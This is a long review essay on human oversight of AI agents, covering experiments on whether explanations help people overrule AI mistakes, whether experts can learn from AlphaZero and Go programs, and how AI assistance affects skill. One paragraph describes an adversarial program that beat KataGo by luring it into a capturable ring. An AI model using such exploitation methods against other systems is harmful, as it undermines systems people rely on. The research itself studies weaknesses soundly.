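In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was favourable, and others answered 20 logic questions like those in American law school admission tests. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and further groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. Everyone found out after each question whether they had been right.

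On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence in any of the three tasks.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less.

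The researchers also tried giving people reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. On a logic question with four options, someone who rightly doubts the AI's answer still has to find the correct one among the other three.

Participants in such experiments may not read the explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to study trust, but noticed that people often spent only a few seconds on an explanation (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*). They analyzed 283 people's predictions of whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, then answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Three of the four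 groups also saw an explanation of how facts such as grades and debts had affected the AI's answer, given through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who received this test, 87% missed it. The researchers concede they hid it too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer. This saves effort, but it also means people pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

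When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Text explanations did little to help people with no AI experience do this. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with AI experience who saw the same explanations switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong.

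These last comparisons are exploratory. The groups with texts and bar charts took part in a later round than the others and received suggestions from a different program, so the format may not be the only reason for their results. Even so, the texts appear to have persuaded newcomers to change their minds without helping them decide when they should.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

A language model can give a correct answer and an incorrect explanation for it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected 160 people classifying photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a short test, participants classified 12 photographs with one of four kinds of help, then six more without any. The AI's answers were always right, but its incorrect explanations attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong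 style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Help received | Correct with this help | Correct afterwards, unaided | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 55% |

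Because the AI was always right, every mistake in the three groups with AI help came from overruling a correct answer. People given correct explanations overruled 7.5% of the AI's answers, and people given incorrect explanations overruled 14%, a statistically significant difference. The group that saw only the answer overruled about 12%, which is too close to 14% to show that an incorrect explanation is worse than none.

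The experiment provides some evidence that a sound explanation stops people from rejecting good answers. For example, a porter who learns why a delivery robot avoids the stairs might stop overruling its route. But the experiment included no wrong answers, so we can't tell whether correct explanations made people more discerning or only more trusting.

The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Participants who had received incorrect explanations improved by about 11 percentage points from the first test. They did worse unaided than those who had received correct explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest sign of harm is that their descriptions of the styles scored significantly lower than those of people who had seen only the AI's answers. An overseer who learns false reasons along with right answers may end up knowing less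 about the task and be less able to judge the AI's next answer.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues think many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because they save people too little work. In their account, people can accept the AI's answer without effort, or they can solve the task themselves or check the answer. People weigh the effort of solving or checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. For example, reading an explanation of an answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage, so people may not check.

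To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones. It also made people more accurate there, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every suggestion. This fits the account, because solving a small maze takes hardly more work than checking a suggested route, while solving a large one takes far more work than checking.

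When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. The researchers then made the errors more obvious by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. The group was very small, and each person faced only about three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer when they can easily see that it is wrong.

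In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking every answer perfectly instead of accepting them all earns a person an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent more at the lower rate.

By the same reasoning, people gain less from checking a reliable agent. If the AI were wrong only one time in 100, a perfect check would earn a person half a cent on average even at the higher rate, and many people would reasonably stop checking. An employer whose agent rarely errs therefore has to make checks take very little effort, or reserve them for actions that could do serious damage.

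Mazes suit this kind of explanation unusually well, because a route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right. Many agents cannot offer such proof. A coding agent can sometimes come close by supplying a test that an engineer can run, but no explanation of a bail score can prove that a defendant will return to court. The maze researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error. For Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for each wrong option, so the wrong answers had no comparably visible error.

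### Studying an agent's play

People might judge an agent better if they studied its decisions methodically. The US Army devised the after-action review to assess its soldiers' training. In the review, a group goes over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues adapted this method for people who have to assess an AI agent.

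Their agent played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which two players buy troops, who then fight along two lanes. To choose a purchase, the agent predicted how its opponent would respond, what the game would look like next and who would win. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of similar games but had never taken a class in AI. A coin toss decided who would use the review method. The experiment then went as follows:

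1. A researcher spent 30 to 40 minutes teaching participants to use the display. They learned that the agent would lose and that their job was to find "problems" in its play.
2. They watched a replay, which paused before one of the agent's decisions, and wrote down what they expected it to buy.
3. They watched the decision and wrote down what the agent had done. The review group also wrote why they thought it had done this and what they would change.
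4. They opened a diagram showing five of the actions the agent had considered, with its predictions for each. They clicked on anything that looked wrong and described the problem. The review group had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, answering the same questions about what, why and what to change. They could also give each problem a label.
5. They did all this again for a second decision, spending between 10 and 40 minutes on each.

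The two diagrams contained ten faults in total. In one fault, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type, when the opponent's only building for that type could produce just one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% after one purchase and 0.1% after an almost identical one. The agent had made these kinds of errors on its own, but the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle for people to notice.

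The review group found 23% of the faults on average, compared with 8% for the others. They also reported about twice as many problems (13 compared with 6), and a larger share of their reports identified real faults (18% compared with 12%). Each of the ten faults was found by more people in the review group than among the others.

The method helped, but people using it still missed more than three-quarters of the ten faults, and most of what they reported was not among them. Khanna and colleagues think that two hours was too short. The review group also spent longer on the task, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time rather than from the questions or the fixed order of work. Both groups saw the same explanations, so the experiment tested a way of using explanations, not whether having them is better than having none.

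Of the experiments on game-playing agents, this one comes closest to testing whether studying an agent's reasoning helps people find its errors. But it didn't test overruling, because participants never had to accept or reject an action. They also knew in advance that the agent would lose. A false prediction deep in the diagram doesn't always lead to a bad purchase, so an overseer who overruled the agent for every fault in its reasoning might block many good actions. The researchers also didn't test whether people who had reviewed two decisions could judge a third more quickly. Each decision takes 10 minutes or more to review, so a person could use the method to decide whether to trust an agent with a job, but not to supervise it while it works.

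Many people found the faults by counting troops or noticing that a building's health had risen when the rules did not allow it. In the review group, people who labelled problems with terms from the game, arithmetic or AI tended to find more faults, though this doesn't show that the labels helped. The diagram showed participants what the agent expected, and they could tell from their knowledge of the game that it was impossible. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that an explanation helps someone judge an answer only if they already know something about the task.

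### Bad explanations or the wrong kind of knowledge?

A defender of the overruling argument can reply that most of these explanations were poor or went unread, so the results don't show that understanding is useless. Spillner and colleagues' participants did read little, but reading for longer did not obviously help them. They were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds over their final answer, and 67% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds. They probably took longer over harder cases, so this doesn't mean that reading did harm. But the text explanations held people's attention longest and still left newcomers to AI almost as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one.

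The complaint about quality is stronger. Bansal and colleagues had a person write or select some of the explanations, and these worked no better than the automatic ones. But the arguments for the logic questions were unrelated to how the AI had reached its answers, so someone could study all of them and learn nothing about its strategy. The experiment is therefore good evidence about persuasive arguments but poor evidence about understanding the AI's strategy.

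Better explanations can help, as the mazes show. But the people who rejected routes through walls only needed to know that walls are solid, not how the AI searched for an exit. The highlighted route gave them an easy way to check one answer, which is error knowledge about a single case. If this is the main way explanations improve overruling, their success is a reason to give overseers things they can check, but little evidence that overseers must learn the agent's strategy.

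The strategy game supports the defender better, because the diagram revealed part of how the agent chose its actions, and people used it to find faults they could not have seen from the purchases alone. An explanation might also expose an improper reason, such as a person's race or gender. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) looked for this benefit with a program that guessed people's occupations, using explanations that highlighted either job-related or gendered words. According to Spitzer and colleagues, the study found that these explanations did not make the resulting decisions fairer.

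The apartment-price experiments provide the most direct reply to the defender. People evidently understood the two-feature formula, but seeing it made them worse at correcting the model's mistake. The experiments tested only one simple model and one kind of error, so the result might not hold for an agent that makes a series of decisions.

A fairer test of the fourth premise would randomly assign half of a group to learn an agent's strategy, and confirm that they had learned it, while the other half practised the task for the same amount of time. Both halves would then accept or reject the same mixture of good and bad actions. The results would support the premise if the people who had learned the strategy caught more errors without blocking more good actions. If the people who had practised did just as well, an employer with a day for training could use it for practice, and would not have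 to reteach the strategy after every update to the agent.

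## Whether people can take over an agent's strategy and use it themselves

Learning an agent's strategy prepares people to work without the agent only if they can use the strategy themselves. Trying to learn it is most worthwhile where the agent is much better than any person, as in chess and Go. Both games also have long records of play, which make it possible to measure what people have learned.

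### Finding ideas worth teaching

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network still came to represent many ideas that human players use. A champion already knows those ideas and could learn only from the others, which may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

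In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) looked for chess ideas that only AlphaZero had and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible moves and replies. The search yields a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. At each position the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to another such list, *v*, which gives each of these numbers a weight. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, written *v* · *z*, measures how strongly the concept is present. They looked for a *v* that is at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at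 every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

For something that good play avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many lists satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size. This sets most weights to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

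Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching, and some applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tried teaching each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The earlier version learned much more from positions illustrating the remaining concepts than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

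A further filter removed concepts that were common in human play. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's, extracted the main patterns from each set, and tried to rebuild each concept from them. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones. Those are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but human players may still have thought of them before.

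### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. They first solved puzzles in which the correct answer was the move AlphaZero would play. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. Each round normally had four puzzles per concept, and each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts.

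| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, so that Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the shelter around Black's king, because the pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid, and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the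 concept as using tactical threats for long-term gains, but admit that their description may not capture it fully, and the grandmasters had to learn it from examples.

The scores are encouraging, but the number of puzzles is very small. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error cannot be below about 0.3 when scores change by whole puzzles and split this way. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so one test could also have been easier by chance.

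A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, any strong player would realise that the obvious move was probably wrong and start looking for strange ones. That could raise the player's score on the new puzzles even if the player had learned none of the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it, since they look for unusual moves anyway. To rule it out, they could have shown other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They made this comparison for the computer pupil but not for the grandmasters.

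Even taken at face value, the result supports the unavailability argument only modestly. The grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the new puzzles. Nobody tested whether they remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them. They were also already superb players, so the lessons could only add to skill they had built by ordinary means.

### Go players after AlphaGo

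Professional Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by the end of 2017 other programs were also stronger than any person. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game.

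They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, one of the superhuman programs. For each decision, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the best move it could find. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. They measured each game's novelty by how early the first move came that produced a sequence never seen in any previous game.

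The quality of players' moves had changed comparatively little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points worse on average.

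The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- By the 21st move, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players could not have memorised the best reply. Their moves improved between the 21st and the 50th as well as in the opening.
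- When an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence, a player who had only memorised that sequence would be lost. Replies to such departures improved too.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They are less able to rule out that players memorised standard corner patterns, called *joseki*, which a player can use even when the rest of the board is new. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the joseki that people play and then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals now study those new patterns and use them in top competitions. Silver also describes a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's, from AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth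 line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and onlookers thought its operator had made a mistake. Silver says the move has since become an accepted part of the game.

Players therefore probably learned some specific patterns from the programs and also became freer in which moves they considered. Either would be useful when the program is switched off. The study cannot separate the programs' influence from other changes in professional Go at the time, but a sudden rise after decades of little change is hard to explain without the programs. The study is better evidence than the chess experiment that people can learn some of a superhuman agent's strategy, and it covers thousands of real games instead of about fifty puzzles. However, the players were professionals with years of training, a strong incentive to improve and plenty of chances to try out the new ideas.

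People can also learn from one program how to beat another. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. It lured KataGo into surrounding some stones with a large ring of KataGo's own stones, then captured the ring, because KataGo failed to recognise the danger in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player without a computer's help. He had learned one of KataGo's weaknesses and a way to exploit it that was simple enough to carry out by hand, but not how to play like KataGo.

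### Learning beside an agent or alone

Most people who work with an agent are not champions, and many have to learn the task while using the agent. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) tested 55 people on a simulated nuclear power plant. Participants had 30 minutes to discover how the plant worked and what their goal was, which was to produce as much energy as possible without damaging the plant. They could choose from 12 actions, such as raising or lowering rods or adding water to the steam generator.

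An agent that had already mastered the plant assisted 44 participants, speaking through either a computer or a humanoid robot. It told them what it would do next and why whenever they asked, for example that it would add water because the level was too low. The other 11 participants had no agent. Everyone then spent 10 minutes running the plant as well as they could and took a written test on the plant's goals and rules.

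During the 30 minutes, the self-taught group took more actions than any of the four assisted groups, which differed in the type of agent and explanation. They also produced more energy and damaged the plant more often. They then scored higher on the written test than three of the four assisted groups. The difference came from questions that described the state of the plant and asked about the effects of an action. But when people ran the plant for 10 minutes, the self-taught group did no better or worse than the others.

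These results make sense if the assisted participants had learned which moves to make without learning much about the plant. Knowing the moves is enough to run the same plant again, because the same conditions recur and the agent's moves still work. Assisted participants whose own first choices had agreed with the agent's more often during training also damaged the plant less in the 10-minute session. But remembered moves didn't help with the situations in the written test. People who follow good advice rarely find out what a bad action does, whereas the self-taught group had found out repeatedly.

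Matarese and colleagues suggest that people also felt freer to experiment without an expert beside them. Another possible explanation is that asking questions and listening to the answers used up some of the 30 minutes. This can't fully explain the difference, because assisted participants were also slower on the steps where they asked nothing. With only 11 people in the self-taught group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers also ran the computer groups in Germany and the others in Italy, though they found no significant difference in what people knew about nuclear power beforehand.

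The result seems to conflict with Spitzer and colleagues' experiment on architectural styles, where people who had seen an AI's answers later did better unaided than people who had worked without help. But the tasks differ in how much feedback they give. A photograph of a building gives no sign that a guess was wrong, so someone working alone may learn little from it. In the power plant simulation, a serious mistake damaged the reactor and forced a restart. When people can see their mistakes as they work, they may gain less from an agent's advice and lose more if it keeps them from making mistakes.

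### Strategies written for people to read

AlphaZero's ideas were hard to put into words, and people received the power-plant agent's strategy one reason at a time. A program can instead learn a strategy in a form that people can read from the start. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) tried this in two ways in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*.

In chess, one program learned rules that each list some features of a position and the move to make when all of them are present. The rule for a fork, for example, is to move a piece to a square from which it attacks two enemy pieces at once. The program learned from 1,297 moves by beginners in online games. On 100 other positions, its rules imitated beginners better than random moves did.

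They also had a neural network write short programs in Karel, a simple language for teaching people to code. The programs steer a character around a grid with instructions such as "while the way ahead is clear, move". On five of six tasks, the best program the network found scored at least as well as the best from an earlier method. The network tried at most 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried hundreds or thousands.

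Krishnan and colleagues count a strategy as successful if a player can understand it and it measurably improves the player's game. They have not yet tested either condition on people. They point to earlier evidence that players who are given the best strategy for a game can use it, and suggest judging readability by substitute measures such as the length of the rules. But a player can read a short rule and still not know when to apply it.

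Another problem is that the strategies people can read are not always the ones worth learning. The chess rules are easy to follow, but they imitate beginners, so a club player would learn nothing from them. A world champion could learn something from AlphaZero's ideas, but the researchers who found them struggled to describe them. A strategy that is both short and powerful, like the trick that beat KataGo, would be ideal for teaching, but an agent's success at a given job may not depend on one.

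### The price of learning from an agent

The people who learned the most from an agent were already experts. A grandmaster who sees a bishop take a detour can work out its purpose from the next few moves, whereas a beginner would see only a wasted move. Schut and colleagues chose top players because they suspected that only experts could learn these ideas, and they note that other people might need a different kind of teaching. The grandmasters also had to give their own answer before seeing AlphaZero's. They were then shown a whole line of play instead of a single recommended move, so they could compare the consequences of their answer with those of AlphaZero's.

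Someone also has to choose the lessons. Schut and colleagues could discard more than 98% of their candidate concepts because they had AlphaZero's network, records of its search and an earlier version to test the concepts on. An employer who buys access to a coding agent usually has none of these. Engineers could still study the agent's better solutions, but they would have to decide for themselves which ones contained a general idea.

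This makes it hard to defend the fourth premise of the unavailability argument, that learning the agent's strategy protects people's performance in a way that ordinary practice does not. The chess and Go players added an agent's ideas to skills they already had, and could have played well without them. The novices at the power plant learned more about the plant by running it themselves. An engineer whose coding agent may go down would probably prepare better by spending a morning fixing a bug by hand than by studying how the agent fixes bugs. The agent's solution is most useful afterwards, when the engineer can compare it with their own.

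## Experiments that take the AI away

Fixing the occasional bug by hand is only worth an engineer's time if relying on an agent would otherwise leave them worse off when it fails. The third premise of the unavailability argument is that it would. Researchers have tested this premise by letting people work with an AI for anywhere from a few minutes to three months, then taking it away and seeing how well they do alone.

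### Losing a skill and gaining less

In the standard design, people do some problems alone, then more with the AI's help, then a final set alone. A second group, chosen at random, does all the same problems without help.

The second group is essential because practice makes people better at most tasks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone can solve 50% of the problems at the start. After an hour, the people who practised with the AI can solve 60% unaided, while those who practised alone can solve 70%. The AI group has improved, but only half as much as the other group. If the AI group could now solve only 45%, less than at the start, that would suggest deskilling, but the researchers would still need the second group to rule out tiredness or a harder final set of problems.

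People who have only gained less skill can still do whatever they could before the agent arrived, so an outage leaves their employer no worse off than it was then. But people who have lost a skill are less useful in an outage than they used to be. An hour is too short to lose a skill that took years to build, so researchers have to follow people through months of work to study this loss, as they have in colonoscopy and customer support.

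### Fractions and reading comprehension

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States and removed the AI without warning. In the first two, people solved fraction problems that started with one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and built up to three. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so people could get the result by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the sidebar, leaving three problems to solve without it. The third experiment used practice questions for the reading part of the SAT, an American college admission test, with five questions before the AI was removed and three after. People could skip any problem.

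| Experiment | People analysed | Correct once the AI was gone | Correct in the group that never had it | Skipped: AI group / other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weakest people remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people on three easy problems before the AI was available, and excluded about 12% of each group. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, and 6 points is the better estimate.

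People who had lost the AI also skipped problems more often, though in the second experiment this difference could easily be due to chance. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest of the gap came from problems they tried and got wrong.

The participants are very unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to instant answers, ordinary work feels slow and tiring, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so anyone who found the last three problems tiresome had little reason to persist. An engineer handling an outage while customers wait usually has more reason to persist.

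At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Correct once it was gone | Change from own first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

Only the people who asked for answers fell below their own starting level. People chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't show that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. The 37 people who ignored the AI had the same practice as the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the three easy problems at the start were too crude to reveal it. Similarly, some of those who asked for answers would probably have done worse than average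 without any AI. The first test was also easier than much of what followed and used different problems, so an 11-point fall doesn't prove that anyone lost a skill.

Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the AI, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. There is some evidence that a learning deficit can persist. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT. According to Liu and colleagues, the students who had used it did worse.

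### Puzzles with a price on help

When people choose how much help to ask for, researchers can't separate the effect of the help from the traits of the people who want it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to solve this problem by charging for help and setting the price at random.

The 124 participants had to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three groups, then alone again. One group never had an AI. In the other two, people could press a button to have the AI reveal the correct position of one randomly chosen object. At that stage, each solved puzzle earned a point worth 15 cents, and each request cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

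All three groups improved on Wu and colleagues' combined measure of speed and accuracy, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute. Between the first stage and the last, the group without AI gained 1.95 objects a minute, from a start of about 2. The group with expensive help gained 1.66, and the group with cheap help gained 1.32.

That is the order the third premise predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help has a one-sided *p* below 0.10. On the more usual two-sided test, *p* would be about 0.2, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The prices also may not have changed people's behaviour much. The group with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average and the other group that could ask did so 3.3 times, but this difference is no more certain than the first. Of the 82 people who could have asked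 for help, 33 never did.

In the final stage, the three groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had been given cheap help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, while people who had never had an AI took 92. Unlike participants in the fraction experiments, these participants earned money for every puzzle they solved, which may be why losing the AI did not make them careless.

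Wu and colleagues also compared people who asked for help with those who never did. Those who asked finished at 3.42 objects a minute, and those who never asked finished at 3.86. The two groups weren't randomly assigned, and people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask. After allowing for starting ability, the researchers found no link between the number of requests and improvement. They found a link between improvement and the share of time people spent working before they asked for help, but it was only just distinguishable from zero.

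### Learning something new with an assistant

Everyone in the fraction experiments had learned fractions at school, but at work people often get an AI and an unfamiliar task at the same time. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) studied this with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a code library that helps a Python program do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the engineers as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

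The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as they could. They all took the quiz without AI, and had to find bugs, read code and answer questions about how Trio works.

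Anthropic reports that the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The group with the assistant had finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it, and that difference could be due to chance.

The engineers with AI learned less, but they didn't lose a skill, since the library was new to everyone. The quiz did not ask anyone to write code, so it doesn't show how the engineers would have managed a third program without the assistant. It is more relevant to overruling, because the gap was widest on the questions about finding bugs, and an engineer who can't find the bug in a piece of code has little basis for rejecting it. Shen and Tamkin think that the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The novices who taught themselves to run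 a simulated power plant had the same advantage.

The researchers used screen recordings to group engineers by how they had worked with the assistant. Four let it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%, the lowest score of any group. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and scored 86%.

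These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own methods, so the two high scorers may have been curious people who would have done well anyway. Still, the low scores have a plain explanation, since all the low scorers had handed over either the writing or the debugging, and the quiz tested what they had handed over. A coding agent that edits and runs files by itself would probably leave its users even less to practise than a chat window does.

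### Designing help that leaves people some practice

If the harm comes from lost practice, an AI that won't do the whole job should cause less harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in high-school mathematics (*PNAS*, 2025). Some students practised with an open chatbot, some with a tutor that gave guidance instead of full answers, and some with no AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with the open chatbot did better than the no-AI group during practice but worse in the exam that followed, and didn't realise their performance had suffered. Most of their conversations with the chatbot included at least one request for a solution.

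Maier and colleagues say the guided tutor prevented this loss. Liu and colleagues, describing the same result more cautiously, say it partly reduced the harm. Students who had used the tutor did no better without it than those who had practised alone. A tutor that withholds answers can also discourage weaker students, and anyone who wants the answer can open another chatbot.

Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available and tried to change what people asked for. In August 2026 they had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. After every problem, some participants received feedback that a language model wrote from the record of their chat. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice and suggested something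 to watch for in the next problem. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer after guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both feedback and points.

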